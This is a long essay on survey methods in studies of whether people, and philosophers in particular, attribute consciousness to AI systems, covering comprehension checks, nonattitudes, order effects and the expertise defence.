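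If the main sample has 1,000 people and the pilot's rate holds exactly, 600 of them understood the vignette, 400 didn't, and 320 said yes. Nobody knows how many of those 320 understood the vignette.

- If all 320 are among the 400 who misunderstood, nobody who understood said yes, and the share is 0 ÷ 600 = 0%.
- If all 320 are among the 600 who understood, the share is 320 ÷ 600, or about 53%.

Any value in between is also possible. If *m* is the share of yes answers among those who misunderstood, the share among those who understood is (0.32 − 0.4*m*) ÷ 0.6. Both shares are 32% only if misunderstanding makes no difference to the answer, and the free-will studies suggest that it often does.

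The range narrows when nearly everyone understands. At 95% comprehension, 50 people misunderstood, so between 270 and 320 of the 950 who understood said yes, or 28% to 34%. In Nadelhoffer and colleagues' studies, 19% of participants avoided the mistake they were tested for. At that rate of comprehension, the range would run from 0% to 100%, so the survey would give no information about how people who understood had answered.

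### Checking each respondent

Researchers can fix this by putting the comprehension questions to the same people who answer the main question, then dropping those who fail and counting the yes answers among the rest. The comprehension questions have to require an inference because, as the check on Universe A shows, recognising a sentence one has just read is little evidence of understanding. For a machine vignette, a researcher might ask whether the machine would protect a part that had been damaged, provided the story implies the answer without stating it.

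Suppose the check finds that 240 of the 600 people who understood the question said yes, as did 80 of the 400 who didn't. That puts the share among those who understood at 40%. But the 600 aren't a random sample of the public. They may be better educated, more patient or more interested in computers than the 400, and any of these differences might affect what they think of machines. If the other 400 had understood, none of them might have said yes, or all of them, so the share for the whole sample could be anywhere from 24% to 64%. Researchers can reweight the 600 to match the public on age and education, but this helps only if the people who failed the check would, if they had understood, have answered like those of the same age and education who passed.

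Fischer and Sytsma excluded 391 of their 638 participants. On average across the first three statements about consciousness, people who failed the attention check rated the duplicate 4.07 out of 7, those who failed only the comprehension check rated it 4.30, and those who passed every check rated it 5.02. So the published result comes from people who were readier than the rest to call a duplicate conscious. We can't tell from the data whether the others would have agreed if they had read more carefully or whether they are a different sort of person.

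A comprehension check can also exclude people who understood the story but don't believe it. Someone convinced that no machine could work as a brain does may say so when asked whether the machine in the story does, and so fail the check. Such people presumably tend to deny that machines are conscious, so excluding them raises the share who say the machine is conscious. Fischer and Sytsma reduced this risk by starting their questions with "According to the story", which lets doubters answer correctly without believing the story.

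Strict checks also require recruiting many more people. At the rate Murray and colleagues found, a free-will survey that kept only people who drew all three correct inferences would have to recruit about 13,900 people to end up with 400. The researchers would then have to find out how many of the 400 had taken a philosophy course, since those who passed might not be typical laypeople.

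## What a rating of machine consciousness measures

A respondent can pass every comprehension check and still have had no opinion on whether a chatbot is conscious before taking the survey. Political scientists call an answer given without a prior opinion a nonattitude, and they have argued since the 1960s about how many answers in ordinary opinion polls are nonattitudes.

### Opinions about a law that never existed

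The argument began with an American election study that interviewed the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, concluded from it that large parts of the electorate had no meaningful beliefs even on issues that politicians had fought over for years. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews the evidence, including a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.5 between people's answers to the same question two years apart. If people were really changing their minds, the changes in each direction must have cancelled out almost exactly, because the totals for and against hardly moved. Answers four years apart also matched about as well as answers two years apart, though real changes of mind should make answers drift further with time.

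Converse proposed instead that some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. Suppose that 40 people in 100 have fixed opinions, evenly divided, and the other 60 toss a coin. In each survey, about 50 people will say yes. About 70 will give the same answer in any two surveys (the 40 with fixed opinions and 30 by luck), which makes the correlation 0.4 however long the researchers wait between them. The model also implies that anyone who switches sides between the first two interviews is answering at random, so their second answer doesn't predict their third. This was almost exactly true of a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, and roughly true of the others.

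Later researchers reanalysed the same interviews and blamed the questions for the changing answers. Someone with a steady but complicated opinion may give opposite answers to a crude question in different years. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argue that most people have conflicting views on most political issues and answer from whatever is on their mind at the time. Knobe says something similar about divided intuitions in philosophy. Smith thinks answers fall on a continuum from empty ones, through weak and changeable opinions, to firm ones.

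When George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked a sample of people from the Cincinnati area about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law the researchers had made up, 33% took sides, though none of them could have had a firm opinion about it. In another of their experiments, according to HuffPost's *Beware*, the share giving an opinion fell from 24% to 4% when people could answer that they hadn't thought much about the issue.

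HuffPost and the polling firm YouGov repeated the question online in 2013 with "unsure" as an option, and 85% chose it. The pollsters told other respondents that President Obama wanted to repeal the act, and 39% of Republicans disagreed with him, compared with 3% of Democrats. When they attributed the idea to Republicans in Congress instead, 28% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans disagreed.

These people were reacting to something in the question rather than answering at random. Smith describes a similar experiment with the Monetary Control Act, a real but very obscure law. Many respondents supported it because they thought it was a plan to curb inflation, but it dealt with bank regulation. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that British people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to have opinions on non-existent policies, while people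 who knew about politics were less likely to. Those who said they were interested may have felt they ought to have a view. People who think of themselves as keeping up with technology may feel the same about AI.

Machine sentience is at least a real subject, but as Caviola warned, many people have given it little thought. Like the supporters of the Monetary Control Act, they may work out an answer from the wording of the question and whatever they associate with robots. Such answers could be quite stable, since someone who has never wondered about ChatGPT but remembers that robots in films have no feelings may say both today and next month that it isn't sentient. Asking the same people twice, as Converse did, would therefore identify only those who answer at random. To identify the others, researchers have to check whether answers change with the order and wording of the questions, and how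 many people choose "don't know" when it is offered.

### How "most people say yes"

In mid-2023, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming asked 300 US residents about ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness. The University of Waterloo's press release, *Is AI conscious?* (2024), was headlined "Most people say yes", and a Live Science report was headlined *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*.

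Participants chose a number from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences") rather than answering yes or no. "Most people" referred to the 67% who chose a number above 1.

The follow-up study shows how much this threshold matters. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) put the same question to 410 US adults in the summer of 2024. A majority, 57%, again chose a number above 1, but the median was 6 and the mean 21.5. Those 235 people averaged about 37, still on the "does not" side of the scale, and at least 30 of them chose 6 or lower. If the researchers had counted only ratings of 7 or more, at most half the sample would have qualified as believers.

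The label at the bottom of the scale is also so strong that someone who thinks ChatGPT is very unlikely to be conscious, but wouldn't say "clearly", has to choose a higher number. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, holds that agnosticism is the only justified position and that there is at least some probability of consciousness in current or future systems. If she rated ChatGPT accordingly, she would be counted among the people who "say yes". A rating of 20 is also ambiguous. One person might choose it because they think there is a one-in-five chance that ChatGPT has a full inner life, and another because they are sure it has a minimal one.

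The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, asks a simpler question. Its survey, described in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024), defines sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences and asks whether any existing robots or AIs have it. Respondents can answer yes, no or not sure. In late 2024 the institute ran the survey twice, once on commercial panels built to match the US census and once on Prolific, the recruitment website that Colombatto and colleagues had used that summer. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares the results.

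| Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 410 people on Prolific, July–August 2024 | Is ChatGPT conscious? (1 to 100) | 57% above 1, median 6 |
| 1,510 people on Prolific, November–December 2024 | Are any current AIs sentient? | 11% yes, 64% no, 25% not sure |
| 1,099 people on census-matched panels, November–December 2024 | Are any current AIs sentient? | 17% yes, 45% no, 38% not sure |

Within a few months, the same website supplied evidence that most Americans see some possibility of consciousness in ChatGPT and that one in nine thinks some current AI is sentient. These findings are compatible. Sentience in the institute's sense is narrower than consciousness, which would lower the second figure, although asking about any current AI, rather than only ChatGPT, should raise it. Most of the gap probably comes from the answer format.

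### The people who aren't sure

A scale from 1 to 100 has no "don't know" option, so unsure people have to choose a number, and every number above 1 counts as attributing some consciousness. Even if every Prolific respondent who was "not sure" about sentience had said yes, the total would have been 36%, which is 21 points short of 57%. Some of that gap presumably comes from people who would say no to a plain question but don't think the answer is quite clear.

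In the census-matched sample, 38% weren't sure, which is high for an opinion poll. Smith reports that explicitly offering "don't know" usually adds 20 to 25 percentage points to the share who choose it. In the 1978 General Social Survey, for example, offering it raised the share from 4.7% to 22.4% on a question about how liberal or conservative respondents were. But 38% is far below the 85% who were unsure about the Public Affairs Act. Taken at face value, these figures place machine sentience between a familiar political question and an invented one.

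"Not sure" doesn't always mean that someone has no opinion. In a survey about wind energy that Smith cites, interviewers judged that 45% of those who answered "don't know" were torn between the alternatives. A well-informed agnostic like Comșa would presumably also answer "not sure" about machine sentience. Some of the 38% must never have considered the question, but others may have been thinking about it for years.

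A stronger invitation to say "no opinion" wouldn't separate the two groups. Hippler and Schwarz (1989), in *'No Opinion'-Filters*, found that the more strongly a survey words such an invitation, the more respondents expect difficult questions they aren't qualified to answer. People then withhold general opinions they do hold. Many are likely to feel unqualified on a subject like consciousness anyway.

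The 1956 election study had a better method. Its interviewers told respondents that they didn't expect everyone to have an opinion, and they recorded "no opinion" separately from "not sure, it depends". On average, about 60% of those who didn't take a side had no opinion, and 34% answered "not sure, it depends". A survey about AI could easily offer "I haven't thought about this" and "I've thought about it and can't decide" as separate answers.

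### Eighteen per cent, then seventeen

The Sentience Institute has surveyed the US public five times. *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that 18% thought some current AIs were sentient in late 2021, and about 17% thought so in November 2026, with a margin of error of about three points. In 2023, Anthis and colleagues found that 18.8% said yes, 42.2% said no and 39.0% were not sure. The 2024 results were similar.

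The totals could be steady even if many Americans had not made up their minds. Converse's voters also produced steady totals, while many of them gave different answers from one interview to the next. If each of over a thousand respondents answered by drawing a card from a pack in which 17% of the cards were marked yes, 45% no and 38% not sure, the share saying yes would nearly always fall between 15% and 19%, year after year. Researchers could distinguish settled opinions from random answers only by going back to the same people. All those who had said yes would say it again if they had settled opinions, but only 17% would if they were drawing cards.

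The institute recruits a new sample each time, and Anthis and colleagues excluded anyone who had taken part before. This is the right way to track the whole public, since answering 86 questions about AI might well change a person's views, but it means the surveys can't measure how stable individual answers are. Interviewing a few hundred of the same people again after a month would help. Most would have forgotten their answers by then, and probably few would have changed their minds.

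The steadiness is also odd because what counted as "current AIs" changed between 2021 and 2026. In 2021, ChatGPT didn't exist and few people had talked to a large language model. By 2026, the term included systems that many people used every day. If the answers depended on what machines can do, we might have expected the share saying yes to change. We can't tell from the totals whether chatbots created believers and sceptics in roughly equal numbers, or whether a good part of the public is answering from a general idea of AI that chatbots have hardly affected.

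Other answers in the same surveys did change. Agreement that sentient AIs should be treated with respect fell from 75% to 64%, and support for welfare standards to protect them fell from 59% to 51%. Ratings of whether AI has emotions and feelings rose between 2021 and 2023, then returned to their 2021 level. So the steady answers about sentience aren't just a result of people answering every question the same way each year.

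Comșa writes that several studies show the public becoming more ready to attribute consciousness to AI. She cites the first ChatGPT study and an early Sentience Institute survey, but these are better evidence that a sizeable minority is ready to do so than that the minority is growing. In the ChatGPT studies, the share choosing the lowest point on the scale rose from 33% in 2023 to 43% a year later. Colombatto and colleagues note that, unlike in the first study, about half the participants in the second began by answering a quiz with advice they believed came from ChatGPT. That group gave slightly higher ratings than the group that rated ChatGPT first (24.2 against 18.7), so the quiz is unlikely to explain the increase in lowest-point ratings. The order effect was borderline, significant on a conventional test but not on the Bayesian one.

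### Which public?

People in the two late-2024 samples answered the same questions in the same weeks, but the samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. The people on Prolific were more educated, more liberal and more familiar with AI. Among them, 64% had conversed with a robot or AI, compared with 29% in the census-matched sample. They were also less inclined to see minds in machines and less worried about the risks. The institute had chosen Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, but this sets quotas only for things like age, sex and ethnicity.

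Giving more weight to the kinds of people the Prolific sample lacked, as researchers often do with unrepresentative samples, wouldn't have corrected its ratings. People in the study with more exposure to AI tended to see more of a mind in it, and Colombatto and Fleming had likewise found that frequent users of ChatGPT rated it as more conscious. The Prolific sample had more exposure to AI than the other sample, so its ratings should have been higher, but they were lower. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that something they hadn't measured was responsible. Psychologists who study what people think of machine minds often recruit on Prolific, so many published averages may be too low to represent the US public.

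Careless clicking can't fully explain why the census-matched sample, drawn from commercial panels, answered differently from the people on Prolific. Random clicking inflates rare answers, since a third of people clicking at random will say yes to a question with three options. If 27% of the census-matched sample had clicked at random and the rest had answered like the people on Prolific, 17% would have said yes, which matches the actual result. But about 56% would then have said no and 27% "not sure", when the actual figures were 45% and 38%. The greater uncertainty in the census-matched sample is therefore probably genuine.

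Some participants on Prolific also don't pay attention. Colombatto and colleagues occasionally asked participants which answer ChatGPT had just recommended, and dropped 82 of their 500 recruits for getting too many of these questions wrong.

### Twenty ratings instead of one

A single rating can't show what the respondent took "conscious" to mean. In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner popularised a method that partly addresses this problem. Researchers ask about many mental capacities and look for ratings that rise and fall together. If people who rate a machine high on fear also tend to rate it high on joy, but not on memory, fear and joy probably belong to one underlying dimension and memory to another. A statistical procedure finds the weighted combination of ratings that accounts for the most variation between answers, then the combination that accounts for the most of the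 remaining variation, and so on. Gray, Gray and Wegner found two dimensions, which they called experience (the capacity to feel) and agency (the capacity to plan and act).

Colombatto and colleagues had participants rate ChatGPT on 20 capacities. Two dimensions accounted for 64% of the variation in ratings. One covered states such as happiness, hope and relief, which had an average rating of 12 out of 100. The other covered capacities such as memory, deciding and knowing, which averaged 59. The rating for consciousness followed the first dimension much more closely than the second.

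Untrained respondents thought ChatGPT fairly intelligent but rated its consciousness at 21.5. This is some of the best evidence that untrained people don't simply take "conscious" to mean "clever". The ratings also fell into two groups, which counts against the idea that respondents were choosing numbers at random.

The researchers had chosen ten of the capacities to represent intelligence and ten to represent experience, which makes finding those two dimensions less impressive. The ten for experience were nearly all emotions, and respondents did not rate whether ChatGPT could see, feel pain or be hungry. Weisman and colleagues used a broader list and found three dimensions, with bodily sensations separate from emotions. A respondent who thinks of consciousness mainly as emotion would produce the same results as one who shares the philosophers' concept.

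Consistent answers also need not reflect opinions that people held before the survey. Republicans and Democrats split along party lines on the fictitious Public Affairs Act once they knew who supported it. Respondents can come up with one idea during a survey, such as "it thinks but it doesn't feel", and apply it to all 20 capacities a few seconds later.

A firmer test is whether the ratings predict what people do. In the quiz, participants said which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer labelled as ChatGPT's, and could then change their own. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice much more often. Ratings of consciousness had almost no relation to advice-taking (a correlation of −0.10), although people who gave higher ones said they trusted ChatGPT more in general (0.25). The quiz wasn't a fair test of the consciousness ratings, since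 being able to feel wouldn't make a machine more likely to know a country's population. A more informative test would be whether people who give high consciousness ratings are more reluctant to insult or delete a chatbot.

### What the chatbot said, and what respondents say

Ratings also depend on how the machine talks. A survey summarised in *AI models as consciousness attributors* found that emotional expression and reflection on its own thinking did more to make a chatbot seem conscious than apparent knowledge did. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives "I might be wrong" as an example of such reflection, and adds references to a personal past as another cue. The same cue made some people more inclined to see consciousness and others less. Perhaps some hear "I might be wrong" as a sign of an inner life and others as a line the developers put in. An average can hide this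 split completely, because strong reactions in opposite directions can cancel out.

Companies influence these cues through training. Comșa asked several chatbots whether they were conscious, and in March 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Flash replied, "The short answer? No." She thinks it highly likely that such replies result from training and aren't genuine self-assessments. Survey respondents who have asked a chatbot the same question may be repeating its answer. That could be one reason ratings of AI emotions fell after 2023, though no survey seems to have tested this.

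Asking people to explain their answers can show where those answers come from. One respondent quoted by the Sentience Institute wrote that AI tools are "non-living tools that don't have the capacity to experience feelings". This person clearly understood that the question was about feelings, but the only reason they gave was that the tools aren't alive, much as Sytsma's respondents pointed out that a robot was metal. The institute picked this quotation for a press release, so it can't show how common the reason is. Written comments are also the part of an online survey that respondents can most easily hand over to a chatbot, in which case researchers would be reading the chatbot's explanation instead of the respondent's.

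HuffPost asked its respondents what they thought the Public Affairs Act was, which was more useful than asking why they held their opinion. Given a few descriptions to choose from, 11% picked an attempt to curb lavish fundraising by politicians, 3% picked a ban on extramarital affairs by members of Congress, and 64% weren't certain. Surveys of machine minds could similarly ask people which AI they had in mind when they answered and what they think goes on inside it.

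## What philosophical training changes

A respondent can have a particular chatbot in mind and know roughly how it works, but still be unsure what "conscious" means. Philosophers have at least studied that question, which is a possible reason to survey them instead. Many also believe they judge difficult cases more accurately than other people. Experiments called this belief into question by showing how easily untrained people's judgements shift, because philosophers had been relying on the same kind of judgement.

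Their usual reply, the expertise defence, goes roughly like this:

1. Laypeople's judgements about philosophical cases change with things that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which they read the cases.
2. Philosophers have spent years learning to apply concepts to cases, and laypeople haven't.
3. This training makes philosophers' judgements more accurate and less sensitive to things that shouldn't matter.
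4. So experiments on laypeople give no reason to distrust philosophers' judgements.

Kirk Ludwig compares philosophers with mathematicians and thinks that training makes philosophers more sensitive to the structure of concepts. Timothy Williamson prefers a comparison with law, where students learn to analyse hypothetical cases by attending to the details that matter. He doesn't claim that a professor is as far ahead of an undergraduate as a chess grandmaster is ahead of a beginner. But he thinks the burden of proof is on the critics, and that until they meet it, we have no more reason to doubt philosophers' skill with thought experiments than their skill at, say, assessing arguments.

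Step 3 is a claim about the effects of training, so it needs evidence. *Are philosophers expert intuiters?* (Gonnerman, Buckner, Weinberg and Alexander 2010) considers three things that might make up philosophers' expertise: better-organised concepts, knowledge of established theories, and practice at thinking about hypothetical situations. It finds no good reason to believe that any of these gives philosophers the protection the defence requires. Skill at one task often fails to carry over to a similar one. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Likewise, a philosopher could be excellent at finding the gap in an argument but no better than a layperson at judging the case the argument starts from.

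### Where the feedback comes from

Psychologists who study expertise find that practice helps most in fields with plenty of clear feedback, such as chess, physics and weather forecasting. Years of experience seem to do little for stockbrokers or for people who run lie-detector tests.

Philosophers get no more feedback than anyone else on whether their intuitions about what machines feel are correct, because checking them would require a generally accepted theory of consciousness. Comșa considers the direct question of whether AI systems can be conscious intractable, since no scientific theory of consciousness has that acceptance.

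Referees and colleagues point out contradictions, missed distinctions and bad arguments in a philosopher's work, so a judgement that survives their criticism is probably at least consistent with the philosopher's other views. It could still be false, and if the philosopher's colleagues all share it, their agreement will feel like confirmation.

Philosophy students get much better feedback on what a question about machine consciousness means than on how to answer it. A tutor can correct a student who says that dreamers aren't conscious because they are asleep, or who takes a high score on an intelligence test as proof of experience. Philosophers agree that these are mistakes even when they agree about little else. So we should expect training to make people better at understanding the question without making them much better at answering it.

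### How philosophers do on tests

In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order of moral dilemmas affected philosophers' judgements at least as much as other people's. They then tried to find philosophers who were immune. In *Professional Philosophers’ Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, they compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

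Each participant read two stories about a runaway boxcar heading for five people. One was Switch, in which somebody diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person instead. The other was either Push, in which somebody shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which somebody pulls a lever that drops a person there. They rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

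Of those who read Switch before Push, 24% rated the two actions equally, compared with 45% of those who read Push first. Some of the disapproval of pushing seems to have carried over to the switch, which got an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Philosophers shifted about as much as the others. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share rating the two actions equally rose from 26% to 56% when Switch came second, compared with a rise from 42% to 52% among the remaining philosophers. The difference between those two shifts may be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that specialists are less affected by the order.

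Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested how wording affects choices. Participants chose between a programme that would save a fixed number of disaster victims and a gamble that might save all of them or none. The first time they faced such a choice, 79% of philosophers took the gamble when the options stated how many people would die, but only 32% did when the same options stated how many would be saved. The other academics answered similarly (83% and 43%).

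Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and consider other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long over the boxcar stories as the other participants, but the order and wording affected them just as much. Having a settled opinion beforehand did not help either. Among philosophers who claimed both expertise and a stable view on this kind of wording effect, 24 of 28 took the gamble in the "die" version, compared with 8 of 19 in the "saved" version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they still find it hard to believe that no level of expertise would help.

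Almost everyone in the comparison group had a doctorate. The study therefore shows that a philosophy doctorate gives no more protection than a doctorate in another field, but it doesn't show whether either gives more protection than having no degree.

Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, compared moral philosophers with laypeople on five moral scenarios, each designed to trigger a different bias. In one, a man on a pier can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Half the participants rated whether he should make a noise "which will result in the five swimmers being saved", and the other half read that it would result in the fisherman being killed. The wording significantly affected laypeople's ratings but not philosophers'. But philosophers were clearly susceptible to the bias in another scenario, the disaster gamble.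 Across all five scenarios, they showed only slightly less bias than laypeople, and the difference could be due to chance.

The philosophers' advantage with the shark may not be real either. Horvath and Wiegmann ran a separate test for each scenario, and say that correcting for the multiple tests would make the lay result non-significant too. They think the evidence supports at most a piecemeal expertise defence, in which philosophers do better with particular biases in particular circumstances, and experiments are needed to find out which. They also failed to reproduce an earlier finding that both groups judge an action differently depending on whether they imagine doing it themselves.

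Guido Löhr ran a similar test with the experience machine, a thought experiment by Robert Nozick. The machine would give you a simulated life full of pleasant experiences, without your knowing it was simulated. Most people refuse to plug in, and many philosophers take this to show that we care about more than how our lives feel. But people are more willing to choose the machine for somebody else. According to *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Dan Weijers found that only 16% of 79 people would plug themselves in, while in a revised version of the story, 54.5% of another 82 said that a man called Boris should choose the machine.

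Löhr found that philosophers were more consistent than laypeople across versions of the case, but they too were biased towards whichever life the story presented as the one they already had. He also examined the reasons people gave, and thought an answer such as "girlfriend would be sad" was not what one would expect from an expert. Training seems to make little difference to whether people would enter the machine. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, a poll of professional philosophers, 13% said they would, close to the 16% Weijers found.

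Philosophers did much better in an earlier experiment by Horvath and Wiegmann about knowledge. About 34% of laypeople agreed that a girl in a story knew the outcome of a coin flip, compared with 4% of specialists in the theory of knowledge. Some laypeople may have taken "knew" to mean only "felt sure", as in "I just knew it would rain". If so, the specialists did better because they recognised which sense of the word the question required.

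Philosophers don't always have this advantage. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* discusses work by Eugen Fischer, Paul Engelhardt and Aurélie Herbelot on the verb "see", which also caused problems in the robot experiments. "Jack sees the problems behind him" makes sense if "sees" means "knows about", but it sounds odd to anyone who pictures Jack looking ahead. Philosophers used language somewhat differently from laypeople, but this didn't reduce their bias towards the visual sense or make their judgements appreciably more accurate.

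Kauppinen argues in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* that tests like these are unfair, because expertise with thought experiments requires considering a scenario in its context. A philosopher writing an article compares a case with similar ones, asks which theories it bears on and has months to change her mind. This is a reasonable defence of published arguments, but not of surveys of philosophers about machines, which also collect quick answers to isolated questions. If Kauppinen is right, the philosophers who rated Jimmy weren't using their expertise either.

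New evidence may soon come from a study by Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe comparing philosophers' intuitions about thought experiments with non-philosophers' answers. Bauer (2026), in *Survey*, announced in July that the two were recruiting philosophers for it.

### What philosophers think about AI

The PhilPapers Survey went to 7,685 philosophers in the autumn of 2020, and 1,785 completed it. Roughly 1,100 of them answered a question about which groups have at least some conscious members. For each group, the table gives the share who accepted or leaned towards the view that it has conscious members, and the share who rejected or leaned against that view.

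| Group | Some are conscious | None are conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn babies | 84.3% | 4.9% |
| Fish | 65.3% | 14.7% |
| Future AI systems | 39.2% | 26.8% |
| Flies | 34.5% | 38.4% |
| Worms | 24.2% | 46.6% |
| Plants | 7.2% | 79.7% |
| Current AI systems | 3.4% | 82.4% |

More philosophers were willing to accept consciousness in future AI systems than in flies, but about a third took neither side on future AI. The 3.4% who were willing to accept it in "current" AI were judging the systems of two years before ChatGPT, so the figure is weak evidence of what the same people would answer now. We also can't use it to conclude that philosophers are more sceptical than the public, 11% to 17% of whom thought some AI was sentient in late 2024, because the public was asked a different question about newer systems.

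Two other results allow a rougher comparison with laypeople. Among philosophers, 62% said there is a hard problem of consciousness, while only 41% of Díaz's lay participants leaned towards seeing one. Similarly, 61% of philosophers said zombies are at least conceivable, but when Fischer and Sytsma gave readers a story about a physical duplicate without using the word "zombie", only about a fifth judged that the duplicate would lack experiences. Part of this second gap must arise because the philosophers were answering questions about possibility, while the laypeople were imagining what would be true in a story. Still, philosophers seem much readier than other people to separate experience from the workings of the brain.

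Philosophers don't agree on what consciousness is, even after years of study. Functionalism was the most popular theory, with 33%, followed by dualism with 22% and identity theory with 13%. Two thirds thought Searle's Chinese room understands nothing, and 18% thought it understands Chinese. Their views don't seem to converge over time either. Among philosophers who took the survey in both 2009 and 2020, the balance of opinion on most questions shifted by less than two percentage points. Individuals could have changed sides in both directions and offset each other, as Converse's voters did, but the figures fit the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds.

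Leading specialists also disagree widely about AI, even though they understand exactly what the question means. Schwitzgebel's 2026 book *AI and Consciousness* reports that in 2023 Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within ten years at roughly one in four. It lists Ned Block, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Searle among those who think conscious AI is a distant prospect, if it is possible at all.

This disagreement makes the expertise defence hard even to test for machines. With the coin flip, researchers could be fairly confident that the girl didn't know, so they could count how many people got it right. For a future AI system, they have no known answer and no consensus among philosophers to use instead. They can still measure whether the order and wording of questions about AI sway philosophers less than other people, but this would show how steady philosophers' judgements are, not whether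 they are true.

### Why philosophers and laypeople disagree about a robot

Most untrained respondents said that the robot Jimmy saw red, while philosophers on average leaned slightly towards denying it. There are at least three explanations, and they may all be partly right.

Training might clarify the question. Philosophers are used to separating the two senses of "see" and assume that another philosopher is asking about experience. Laypeople may not notice the difference. Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025) introduces a primer by Susan Schneider, Schwitzgebel and two colleagues, who worry that nonspecialists may not know how to distinguish consciousness from related ideas such as agency. On this explanation, the two groups disagree about Jimmy because they answered different questions.

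Training might instead teach students a theory. After reading in one textbook after another that pains and colour experiences belong to a single class, they may start to judge robots accordingly. Something like this may have happened with pain. Reuter describes a standard view among philosophers that there are no unfelt pains and that no one can feel a pain without having one. But when he and his colleagues told people about Jenny, a woman who has taken an antidepressant and suddenly feels what seems to be a pain in her ankle, 65% said she might merely have hallucinated it. Philosophers who find that impossible may have agreed with the 65% before their training.

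The last explanation is selection, which means that people with certain leanings choose philosophy or stay in it. Someone who wondered as a child whether other people see the same colours is more likely to take a philosophy of mind course than someone who finds the question silly. Researchers at Aarhus and Bristol are asking academics familiar with consciousness research about their own experiences as well as their theories, to learn whether differences in people's experience help explain why some become dualists and others physicalists (Experimental Philosophy Blog, 2026). A link would suggest that some of the disagreement existed before people studied the subject, although years of thinking about consciousness could also change how they describe their experiences.

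The explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | New philosophy students | After a course on consciousness | When the question is clearly about experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training clarifies | Answer like other people | Move in the same direction whoever teaches them | The gap mostly closes |
| Training instils a theory | Answer like other people | Move towards the view that their teacher favours | The gap remains |
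| Selection | Already answer like philosophers | Hardly move | The gap remains |

The last column is the easiest to test, though such a question is hard to write for laypeople because there are few everyday words for experience. Replacing "saw red" with "experienced red" made little difference to laypeople's answers, which counts slightly against clarification. Researchers could also ask philosophers whether Jimmy "detected" red. If the two groups disagree only because they understand "see" differently, philosophers should say yes about as readily as laypeople say that Jimmy saw red.

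### Following students over time

Comparing professors with the public at a single point in time can't separate the effects of training from those of selection. Researchers at the University of Warsaw instead followed 226 undergraduates in philosophy and cognitive science from the time they arrived, asking them about the same ten thought experiments up to seven times over three and a half years. Students answered on a scale from −5 (a confident no) to +5 (a confident yes).

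The clearest changes came after the first semester, when philosophy students took a course on the theory of knowledge. One case they studied was of the kind Edmund Gettier made famous, in which someone has good reason for a belief that is true only by luck. Most students already denied that this was knowledge, and the philosophy students' average moved 1.6 points further in that direction. Another case involved a driver who looks at a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes. Before the course, most philosophy students said that he knows it is a barn, but afterward most said that he doesn't. The cognitive science students didn't change their minds about either case.

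The philosophy students barely changed their answers about a man who has a device in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, though he has no idea why he has them. This is also a case about knowledge, but as far as the researchers know, the teachers didn't cover it. If the course had given students a general skill at judging such cases, their answers to this one should have changed too. The researchers suspect that students mostly adopted the verdicts their teachers endorsed.

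Training could produce these results by instilling a theory, or at least a set of answers. It could also produce them by clarifying the particular cases taught, since the lecturers said they had taken pains to make sure students understood the Gettier and barn cases. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give students a new story with the same structure but different details. Students who had understood the point about luck would apply it to the new story, while those who had memorised an answer about barns might not.

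The effects of teaching may also wear off. In Horvath and Wiegmann's earlier experiments, professional epistemologists tended to say that people in stories like the barn case do have knowledge, the answer the Warsaw students had given before the course. A judgement can evidently remain the textbook consensus even when most specialists don't share it.

The study found limited evidence for selection. Philosophy students differed from the cognitive science students at the outset on two of the ten cases. Students who dropped out of the study early had given much the same answers as those who stayed, so there was no sign that the degree drives out people with unorthodox intuitions. But the cognitive science students had chosen a degree with about 150 hours of compulsory philosophy, so they are a poor stand-in for people with no interest in the subject. None of the ten cases was about whether a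 machine has experiences. Testing that would require repeating the study with Jimmy and a brain simulation, starting before the first lecture on the philosophy of mind.

### Matching, lotteries and the computer mouse

Matched samples can rule out some simpler explanations of the gap. Philosophers have more education than the average survey respondent, and perhaps people with doctorates in any subject are stricter about saying that a robot sees. Researchers could check by comparing philosophers with historians of the same age and education, much as Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared philosophers with other academics. Any remaining gap could still come from training or selection, because the historians didn't choose philosophy. A more informative comparison group would be people who applied to study philosophy but did something else.

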